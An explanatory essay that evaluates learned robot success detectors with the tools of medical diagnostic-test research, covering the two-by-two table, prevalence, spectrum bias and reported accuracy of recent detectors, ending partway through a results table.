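# Evaluating learned success detectors as diagnostic tests

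## What does it mean to treat a success detector as a diagnostic test?

A success detector is a model that takes a task instruction and a recording of an attempt, and returns a verdict of success or failure. Robotics researchers use detectors to reward a robot during training, select recordings for training data, compare controllers, and decide whether a robot should try again. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, who tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 robot attempts in *FailBench* (2026), point out that people typically use the verdict "as though it were ground truth".

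Medical tests such as lung scans and blood tests err at some rate, and researchers estimate that rate by comparing the results with those of a more accurate method of diagnosis, which is usually slower or riskier. Researchers can evaluate a success detector the same way. They count the failures it labels as successes separately from the successes it labels as failures, and record which cases the counts came from.

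### The reward loop

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The part that acts is the policy, which for a robot arm is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and puts out the next movement. The robot runs the policy for one attempt, called an episode, and a reward function assigns a number to each step of it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that movements which led to reward become more likely. The robot tries again with the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats, often for hours. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

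$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount, usually a little below one, that makes later reward count for less. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest possible reward, 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Maximising the sum then comes down to maximising the probability of success, with a mild preference for succeeding early. Apart from human demonstrations and corrections, that one number is all the information about the task that enters the loop.

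Success is easy to measure in a simulator because the physics engine holds the exact position of every object, so a programmer can write a rule such as "the peg is within a millimetre of the bottom of the hole". *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that such rules work only in simulation, because on a real table a camera system can only estimate where things are. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how earlier researchers added instruments for each new task, such as thermal cameras to follow a poured liquid, motion capture to follow objects, and an accelerometer bolted to a door. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, gives the same difficulty as its reason for learning the reward from images, since a robot typically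 needs a perception system just to tell whether it has succeeded.

A person can usually tell at a glance whether an outcome is a success, and Singh and colleagues observe that judging this is often easier than writing a program to do it. But one training run on a real robot produces tens or hundreds of thousands of states, more than anyone will label. A success detector learns from a small sample of human judgements, or from general training on pictures and text, and then labels the remaining states automatically.

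### Three kinds of detector

The kind of detector that takes the least effort to build is a small image classifier for a single task. Luo and colleagues steered the robot by hand to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which took around five minutes, and trained a classifier that generally exceeded 95% accuracy on its evaluation set. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, used the same method for four industrial insertion tasks, with about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. To reduce false acceptances, they included negatives that look like successes, such as a memory module pushed only partway into its slot. They froze each classifier before policy training began.

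Fine-tuning a vision-language model costs more, but one model can cover more tasks. The model has already learned from huge collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a picture. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) framed success detection as such a question ("did the robot successfully do the following?") and fine-tuned a model called Flamingo on clips that people had labelled yes or no. This one model handled six gear-handling tasks, where the older approach used six separate classifiers. Chen (2026) describes a current example in *RoboJev*. This detector was fine-tuned on data from 52,598 episodes. It takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success computed from the model's scores for the words "true" and "false".

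The remaining option is to prompt a general model without training it further. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The method compares the current camera frame with descriptions of the goal and of other goals, then turns the relative match into a probability. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a score from the probability that a general vision-language model assigns to the answer that the task is complete. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* advertises success detection from images and video as a highlight of its robot-reasoning model.

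All of these models produce a score first. A threshold turns the score into a verdict:

$$r = 1 \text{ if } p > \beta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $\beta$ is the threshold. Chen uses a threshold of 0.5, while Johannsmeier and Narang use 0.85. A higher threshold accepts fewer failures but rejects more real successes, so setting it means choosing which error to prefer. Some systems use no threshold. *SERL*, for instance, defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability, and a detector used that way has no error rates until someone picks a threshold.

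### The two-by-two table

Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett wrote in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, a series that taught physicians how to read research, that learning how accurate a test is requires comparing it with the truth. In practice, "the truth" is a reference standard, the best determination available. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, the reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's arteries taken after an injection of dye. For a robot episode, it is the simulator's internal state or a careful human label.

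Suppose a detector judges 1,000 episodes, of which 200 truly succeeded. A positive verdict means the detector declared success. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict ("success") | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Negative verdict ("failure") | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Every standard measure of accuracy comes out of these four inner cells.

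| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of true successes that the detector accepts | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Specificity: share of true failures that it rejects | 760 / 800 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value: share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded | 180 / 220 | 81.8% |
| Negative predictive value: share of rejected episodes that truly failed | 760 / 780 | 97.4% |
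| Positive likelihood ratio: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.90 / 0.05 | 18 |
| Negative likelihood ratio: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.10 / 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of sensitivity and specificity | (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 | 92.5% |
| Youden's J: sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.85 |

The list deliberately omits plain accuracy because it can be high even when a detector is useless. Accuracy here is 94%, but a detector that rejected everything would score 80%. The 95% that Luo and colleagues report for their classifiers has the same weakness. If the evaluation images had the same five-to-one mix of failures to successes as the training images, a classifier that missed 30% of successes and never accepted a failure would score 95%, as would one that caught every success and accepted 6% of failures. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two classifiers, though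 they would behave very differently as sources of reward.

Balanced accuracy and Youden's J remove that problem by giving successes and failures equal weight, however many there are of each. They carry the same information, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A J of zero means that the detector accepts failures as often as it accepts successes, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. In *FailBench*, RoboFAC-7B, a detector built specifically for robot failures, returned "failure" almost regardless of the video. It was right every time on a set made up only of failures, but its balanced accuracy averaged 0.51 over the thirteen sets that contained both outcomes, against 0.50 for a coin toss.

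The table describes the detector at one threshold, and changing the threshold changes the table. The same is true in medicine when a test returns grades instead of a yes or no. Jaeschke and colleagues reproduce results from PIOPED, a study of lung scans, for 251 patients who had a clot and 630 who did not. If only a "high probability" scan counts as positive, sensitivity works out to 41% and specificity to 98%. For the same patients and scans, counting "intermediate probability" as positive too raises sensitivity to 82% and lowers specificity to 63%.

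AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. It can be calculated even for the invented table, which has only two possible scores, accept and reject. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one success and one failure. The detector accepted the success and rejected the failure in 136,800 of them, and gave both the same verdict in 22,400. Adding half of the ties to the 136,800 gives 148,000, or 0.925 of the pairs, which equals the balanced accuracy. The two are always equal when only the verdicts are available. With full scores, the AUROC is normally higher. *TOPReward* gives an AUROC of 0.965 for a prompted model on 279 robot attempts, against 0.930 for a competing model trained specifically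 to score robot attempts.

A good AUROC does not guarantee good verdicts, because verdicts also depend on the threshold. Chen compared *RoboJev* with the model it started from, using the same frames from the same 268 episodes. AUROC was only slightly higher for *RoboJev* (0.993, up from 0.979), but balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. The starting model already ranked episodes well, so a better threshold would probably have closed part of the gap in balanced accuracy.

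A "case" can be a single image or a whole episode. The small classifiers classify single images, several times a second, while the table above counts whole episodes. In the setup of Baumli and colleagues, the episode ends as a success at the first image that clears the threshold, so a single wrongly accepted image turns a failed episode into a false success. If a classifier wrongly accepted one failed image in a thousand and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept 14% of failed 150-step episodes. Errors within an episode tend to cluster because neighbouring images look alike, so the real figure should lie between 0.1% and 14%. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% per image can therefore have a much lower specificity per episode, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

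### Why prevalence matters

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table. If the policy improved and produced twice as many successes of the same kind, both would stay where they are. The predictive values use rows, which mix the columns, so they move with the success prevalence, the share of episodes that truly succeed. Writing $\pi$ for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the positive predictive value is

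$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{Se}\,\pi}{\text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with arithmetic simple enough to do in one's head. The user converts the prevalence to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds of success are 0.25 to 1. A positive verdict multiplies them by 18, giving 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 81.8%. Jaeschke and colleagues call likelihood ratios a test's "properties" because they describe the test, while the user supplies the prevalence.

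Now hold the invented detector fixed at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and let the policy's true success rate vary.

| True success rate | Share of episodes accepted | Accepted episodes that truly succeeded | Rejected episodes that truly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 99.4% | 51.4% |

In the top row, 100 of 10,000 episodes succeed, and the detector accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 9,900 failures, which is 495 episodes. The policy therefore receives 585 rewards, about 85% of them for failures. Anyone who relied only on the detector's output would also estimate the policy's success rate at nearly six times its true value. Similarly, when physicians screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even though the test is a good one.

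During training, a policy can move from the top of this table to the bottom. On a timing-belt assembly task, Luo and colleagues found that a policy trained only to imitate human data succeeded in 2% of trials, while six hours of reinforcement learning produced one that succeeded in 100%. Starting from human demonstrations, as they did, helps to avoid the worst of the top row, which is where a policy learning a hard task from scratch begins. Near the bottom of the table, the problem shifts to rejections. About half of them are wrong, while acceptances are almost always right.

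### Reversed labels in failure detection

Many robotics papers evaluate detectors of failure instead of success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treat failure as the positive case, so their true positive rate is specificity in the success convention, and their true negative rate is sensitivity. The positive and negative predictive values also swap. For the invented detector, a "failure" verdict read as a positive would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 instead of 18. Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and AUROC are the same under both conventions (for AUROC, provided one also reverses the score), so they are the safest figures to compare between them. The unit of scoring can still differ. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* counts an alarm at any moment of a failed episode as correct,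 while *Robot-WATCHDOG* scores every step.

### The correspondence with medicine

| Medicine | Robot training |
|---|---|
| Patient | Episode |
| Disease present | Episode truly succeeded |
| Test result | Detector's verdict |
| Reference standard, such as an angiogram or biopsy | Simulator state or careful human label |
| Prevalence of the disease | Share of episodes that truly succeed |
| Treatment decision | Policy update |

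Success can take the place of disease here because the arithmetic only needs a condition that is present or absent. The last row shows the consequences of errors. A false positive in medicine leads a physician to treat a healthy person, while one in training leads the algorithm to make the behaviour of a failed episode more likely. The reference standard is imperfect in both fields. Du and colleagues put human-level balanced accuracy at only around 88% on their simulated household tasks, because the people labelling the episodes disagreed.

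Jaeschke and colleagues have two main requirements for a study of a diagnostic test: it should compare the test independently with a reference standard, with the people judging each result unaware of the other, and its patients should resemble those on whom physicians will use the test. Physicians call the error of ignoring the second requirement spectrum bias. With enough labelling effort, the developer of a success detector can meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet because the episodes that matter do not exist at the time of testing. A policy will produce them later, after the detector's verdicts have changed its behavior. Wan and colleagues report that none of the agreement rates in their survey came from episodes produced by searching for the verifier's mistakes, whereas training on a verifier's score amounts to such a search. Developers therefore measure a detector's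 sensitivity and specificity on one set of episodes but rely on those measurements during training for another set, which the detector's own verdicts help create, and it is unclear how much of the measured accuracy carries over.

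## What is spectrum bias, and how much has it distorted medical tests?

Medicine met the problem of accuracy that doesn't carry over decades before robotics did. In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, why so many tests had looked excellent when researchers introduced them and then proved valueless in practice. They put much of the blame on the people researchers had first tried the tests on. The spectrum in their title is the mix of those people: how advanced the disease was in those who had it, and what else was wrong with those who did not. (They also criticised studies in which the test result could influence the final diagnosis, which is a fault in the reference standard.)

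### Two tests that disappointed

One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance in the blood. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, writing during the dispute over CEA, describe how Gold and colleagues isolated what appeared to be a marker specific to cancers of the digestive tract. It is called embryonic because the gut of the early fetus also contains it. Early evidence made a blood test for bowel cancer seem within reach. Jaeschke and colleagues report in their guide for physicians that 35 of 36 people with known, advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised levels, while healthy people, pregnant women and patients with various other conditions had much lower ones.

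The test did worse when other groups tried it on other people. *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in Whole Serum* (MacSween, Warner and colleagues, 1972) reported positive results for 85% of cancers localized to the colon, but also for patients with other cancers, chiefly of the lung and breast, and for some patients with no cancer. Extracting the serum with acid turned many of these results negative, though generally not those from patients with alcoholic cirrhosis or pancreatitis. Sensitivity also fell when researchers included less advanced bowel cancers. Physicians gave up on using CEA to detect the disease, although they still use it to monitor patients already diagnosed.

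The other example was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Some white blood cells turn this yellow dye dark blue, and researchers reported in the late 1960s that the share of cells doing so separated patients with bacterial infections from patients with other illnesses. Physicians could then have used the test to decide which feverish patients needed antibiotics. Other researchers later found positive results in patients with malaria or lymphoma and in healthy newborns, and negative results in some patients with proven bacterial infections.

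Starting with clear cases was sensible, because a test that can't tell advanced cancer from good health needs no further study. The mistake was to assume that a physician would get the same accuracy in a clinic, where most patients are tested because their diagnosis is in doubt. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the usual comparison as one between "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Including very sick patients raises the measured sensitivity, and including very healthy people raises the measured specificity.

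### Sensitivity and specificity are averages

Suppose a disease comes in several kinds, such as early and advanced. Let $w_k$ be the share of diseased people who have kind $k$, and $\text{Se}_k$ the test's sensitivity for that kind. Likewise, let $v_m$ be the share of people without the disease who belong to group $m$, and $\text{Sp}_m$ the specificity in that group. Then

$$\text{Se} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{Se}_k \qquad\qquad \text{Sp} = \sum_m v_m\,\text{Sp}_m$$

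The weights describe the people, and the researchers who recruit them choose those weights, deliberately or otherwise. The error from carrying a study's sensitivity over to a clinic is

$$\text{Se}^{\text{clinic}} - \text{Se}^{\text{study}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{clinic}} - w_k^{\text{study}}\right)\text{Se}_k$$

and specificity has an equation of the same form. Barring a lucky cancellation, the error is zero only if the clinic has the same mix as the study or if the test does equally well on every kind.

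Here is an invented blood test for bowel cancer, with the same chemistry and the same cut-off in both places.

| Kind of person | Correct results | Share in the study | Share in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | 95% | 90% of cancers | 30% of cancers |
| Early cancer | 50% | 10% of cancers | 70% of cancers |
| Healthy | 99% | 95% of non-cancers | 20% of non-cancers |
| Other bowel disease | 70% | 5% of non-cancers | 80% of non-cancers |

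The test's sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% in the study but 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5% in the clinic, and its specificity drops from 97.6% to 75.8%. If a fifth of the clinic's patients have cancer, a positive result there means a 40% chance of cancer, but a physician relying on the study would estimate 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to a success detector, with kinds of failed episode in place of kinds of healthy person. The detector in the earlier two-by-two table rejected 760 of 800 failures, a specificity of 95%. That figure could come from rejecting 99% of 720 plain failures but only 59% of 80 near-misses, meaning failures that look much like successes. If half of the 800 failures were near-misses instead, the same rejection rates would give a specificity of 79%. The detector would accept 168 failures instead of 40, and barely half of the accepted episodes would be real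 successes. AUROC has the same problem because it is also a weighted average, taken over every pairing of a kind of success with a kind of failure.

Some diseases are a matter of degree, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) simulates one. A person has the disease if some true quantity, such as fasting blood glucose, reaches a cut-off, and the test gives a noisy estimate of that quantity. The test is nearly always right for people far from the cut-off and close to chance for people right next to it, so its accuracy depends on how many people are near the cut-off. When Usher-Smith and colleagues shifted the whole population towards lower values, fewer people had the disease and those who still did were mostly borderline, so sensitivity fell. Specificity rose because the people without the disease were now further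 from the cut-off. Each varied by about 30 percentage points across the simulated range. When they instead gave the population two separate peaks, as happens when researchers recruit the sick and the healthy from different places, fewer people were near the cut-off. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were then 98% and 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-peaked population.

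They then describe a hypothetical family doctor who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, such as a sore throat or a blocked nose. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. Both calculations use the correct local prevalence, so correcting for prevalence removes only part of the error.

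### How large the distortion has been

One of the clearest measurements of spectrum bias comes from a study of the urine dipstick test for infection. In *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) studied 366 consecutive adults whose clinicians had ordered a urine test, using a laboratory culture as the reference standard. They divided the patients by how likely an infection seemed from signs and symptoms alone.

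| Suspicion before the test | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 107 | 92% | 42% | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% or below | 259 | 56% | 78% | 2.5 | 0.56 |

A negative dipstick cut the odds of infection by about 80% in patients who already seemed infected, but by less than half in the others. The 92% sensitivity would have misled anyone using the test to rule out infection in patients with vague symptoms.

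Lachs and colleagues enrolled patients as they arrived, so both groups were real clinical groups. Many researchers instead recruit people known to have the disease and a separate comparison group. Epidemiologists call this a case-control or two-gate design, because the two groups enter the study by different criteria. In a single-gate study, everyone enters for the same reason, usually a suspicion of the disease, and is diagnosed later. According to a textbook chapter from UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, two-gate studies tend to include people whose true status is clearer than it is in practice. Researchers who start from a known diagnosis tend to find patients whose diagnosis was never in much doubt.

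To compare the designs, researchers needed a single number for accuracy, and they chose the diagnostic odds ratio:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{Se}}{1-\text{Se}} \times \frac{\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Sp}}$$

The diagnostic odds ratio equals the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, and is 1 for a useless test. In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) collected 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests, and compared studies of the same test that differed in design. Studies with a separate control group gave a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as those with a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). This was the largest effect they reported. The next largest was a 2.2-fold increase in studies that used different reference standards for positive and negative results.

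A threefold inflation of the odds ratio changes sensitivity and specificity by much less than a factor of three. The invented detector, at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has an odds ratio of 9 × 19 = 171. If those figures had come from a two-gate study with a typical threefold inflation, the odds ratio in realistic use would be 57. Splitting the loss evenly between sensitivity and specificity would lower them to about 84% and 92%. The detector would then accept about 8% of failures instead of 5%, which matters a lot when most episodes are failures.

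The threefold figure is an average, and later work makes it look less dependable as a correction factor. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had an odds ratio 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data fit anything from a modest underestimate to a very large exaggeration. The effect of the design also varied between medical topics, and Rutjes and colleagues concluded that its size may depend on the situation. The evidence was stronger for a milder fault, not enrolling patients consecutively, which lets researchers skip awkward cases. Studies with this fault had odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1).

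Pavlou and colleagues give an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. With consecutive patients, emergency clinicians reached a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Other researchers, who did not enrol patients consecutively, reported 100% sensitivity and at least 91.8% specificity. Differences between the people doing the scanning could explain some of that gap. Researchers can also lose difficult cases after enrolment by dropping results they can't interpret. In a meta-analysis of heart scans that Pavlou and colleagues cite, the area under the curve was 0.93 when the researchers counted unreadable results as errors and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled them in other ways. Researchers do much the same thing when they build a test set for a success detector and drop the episodes on which human labellers disagreed.

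Such faults are still common. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations that Lijmer and colleagues examined met all eight of their criteria for good design. In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, a meta-analysis of tests for blood clots, 120 of the 308 rated studies had a low risk of bias throughout.

These comparisons are between different studies, which differ in many ways besides their spectrum. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, avoided this problem by changing the spectrum within a single set of results. They had 856 blood samples from a random sample of residents of one German county. Their reference standard was a laboratory measurement of how well each sample neutralised a stand-in for the virus, with a value of 20 or more counted as positive.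 They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests on all 856 samples, then removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100 and calculated it again. They fixed these limits in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not choose the limits to get a striking result.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity without borderline samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity without borderline samples |
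|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house ELISA (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Deleting the borderline samples was bound to raise measured accuracy. The YHLO test missed 14.7% of positive samples before the deletion and 4.1% after it, although the test itself hadn't changed. Specificity could rise only slightly because it was already so high. Roche's spike test was clearly better than its nucleoprotein test on the full set of samples, but very slightly worse without the borderline ones. Einhauser and colleagues note that the figures from the trimmed set resemble the manufacturers' own. That would be expected if manufacturers had validated their early tests on blood from people with obvious Covid and blood stored from before the pandemic.

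### Accuracy that moves with prevalence

Hospitals and screening programmes differ in both their mix of cases and the prevalence of disease, so a test's sensitivity and specificity should vary with prevalence. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) checked this in 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies and found a statistically significant association in eight of the meta-analyses. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, and sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Usher-Smith and colleagues put the drop in specificity at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence.

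Prevalence does not cause these changes by itself, because adding more patients of exactly the same kinds does not change either average. Leeflang and colleagues think that something else, such as the spectrum of patients, probably affects both prevalence and accuracy, and they advise clinicians to use prevalence as a rough guide to which studies resemble their own practice. A different spectrum of patients would explain the fall in specificity, since even the patients without the disease in a specialist clinic usually have something that made another doctor suspect it.

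### Bias or effect?

Medical writers disagree over what to call this. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's accuracy normally varies between groups of patients, even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a sensitivity measured only in advanced cancer is correct for advanced cancer. Others keep the older term, "spectrum bias". Both terms are useful, because the spectrum effect is the real difference in accuracy between kinds of case, while spectrum bias is the error of assuming that accuracy measured on one mix of cases applies to another.

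Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, instead call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups a spectrum effect. They call it a bias only if there is also a difference in the likelihood ratios, which determine how much a result should change a physician's mind. They applied this distinction to 1,781 women who had both a cervical smear and the reference standard, an examination of the cervix with a biopsy of anything abnormal.

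| Setting | Women | Had the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referred after an abnormal smear | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |

This is bias by their definition. In the screening group, a positive smear meant about a 41% chance of disease, but a physician who used the referral clinic's likelihood ratio would have estimated 12%. In the referral clinic, the actual chance was 79%, but the screening group's ratio would have given 95%.

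Some of the difference arose because the routine readers knew why each woman had come. When pathologists read the same slides without that information, the positive likelihood ratios moved closer together, to 9.0 and 3.9. The setting also no longer had an independent effect on these readings' likelihood ratios once Elie and Coste adjusted for age and for infection with human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. An apparent spectrum effect can therefore come partly from what the reader knows about the patient.

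Their criterion asks the right practical question, but it cannot separate two truly different phenomena. For a test with only two results, the likelihood ratios fix the specificity:

$$\text{Sp} = \frac{\text{LR}^+ - 1}{\text{LR}^+ - \text{LR}^-}$$

and sensitivity follows from it. If both likelihood ratios stay exactly the same, then so do sensitivity and specificity. An "effect without bias" must therefore be a case where one ratio moved and the other didn't, or where the movement was too small for the study to detect. Age is an example of how slippery this gets: in the routine readings it had no significant effect on the likelihood ratios after adjustment, although the unadjusted positive ratios were 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for the rest. It seems better to ask how much a change in the likelihood ratios would alter a decision than to sort subgroup differences into two bins.

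### When the spectrum matters little

Spectrum bias hardly affects the measured accuracy of some tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of an automated test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in tissue or pus from the spine. Four of the studies had separate control groups, and the reviewers repeated the analysis without those four.

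| Studies included | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 77% (66 to 86) | 100% (99 to 100) |
| Five without separate control groups | 80% (59 to 92) | 99% (96 to 100) |

Spectrum bias should have made the remaining studies look worse, but sensitivity rose slightly. With only five studies left, the interval is too wide to rule out a real drop in sensitivity. It leaves much less room for a drop in specificity, probably because other infections and tumours of the spine can look like tuberculosis on a scan but do not contain the bacterium's DNA. The test therefore clears patients with these diseases about as easily as healthy people, so specificity is nearly equal in the two groups and changing their weights in the average changes almost nothing. CEA did not have this advantage, because several other diseases also raise it.

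A success detector that works from camera images is more exposed to spectrum bias. A memory module pushed partway into its slot may look only a few pixels different from one pushed all the way in, so the detector's specificity could be far lower for near-misses than for plain failures. Developers can measure this gap if their test episodes include enough near-misses to count separately.

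## How accurate are current success detectors, and how far does the answer depend on the test episodes?

Recent detectors score from 95% balanced accuracy down to chance level, and the choice of test episodes accounts for much of that range. One of the best current detectors scores 17 points lower on episodes from other laboratories than on episodes from its own robot.

Du and colleagues were already concerned in 2023 that accuracy might depend on the test episodes. They tested their detector, which used a question format they called SuccessVQA, on instructions and environments it had not seen in training. Other researchers scored a robot's video by its similarity to a written instruction or a demonstration. In 2026, several groups released general detectors fine-tuned on at least tens of thousands of recordings from many kinds of robot, and each group built or chose its own test.

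### Tests built by the developers

Failed attempts for training a general detector are scarce because the big public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from successful recordings. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot", or kept the instruction and cut the video off early. They also added recordings that include natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on the same type of robot and people score each attempt. The detector scores progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

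Lee and colleagues' test set has 2,831 episodes and shares no task descriptions with the training set. A person checked every test example, and the researchers discarded any whose label was not confirmed. They measured the average distance between the predicted and true scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Average error, whole test | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
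| Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it started from | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| RoboReward 4B, trained without the constructed failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboReward 8B came first of 22 models, but fine-tuning cut its error by 25% on the whole test and by only 9% on RoboArena. In the last two rows, adding constructed failures to the training data cut the overall error by more than 40% but didn't reduce it on natural failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that constructed failures give the model the breadth that RoboArena, with its single type of robot, lacks. That may be right, but the same procedure produced the failures in the test, so the comparison can't rule out that the model improved by learning what that procedure's failures look like.

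Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, took more care over the test episodes. They recorded 976 new ones at three institutions, using six kinds of robot or human hand, three of which were absent from their million training recordings. Most of their results concern ranking, but they also tested failure detection on 100 attempts by one robot at seven tasks. They reported F1, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive verdicts that were right. *Robometer* averaged 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

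F1 depends on which outcome counts as positive. Seventy of the 100 attempts failed, so if failure were the positive case, a detector that labeled every attempt a failure would score about 0.82 and outscore all the detectors compared. Success was probably the positive case, since one competing detector that labeled most attempts failures scored zero on five tasks.

### RoboJev away from home

*RoboJev* scored the 95.2% when Chen tested it on 268 episodes from ArmnetBench, a collection of attempts by seven policies on the low-cost SO-101 arm. Its training data included other recording sessions from the same collection. Chen also tested *RoboJev* on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots left out of the robot-specific training. These episodes came from recordings that Liang and colleagues had made for their own test.

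| Detector | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen laboratories | AUROC, SO-101 | AUROC, unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| Its starting model, same frames | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.989 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.978 | 0.861 |
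| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.980 | 0.869 |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.777 | 0.818 |

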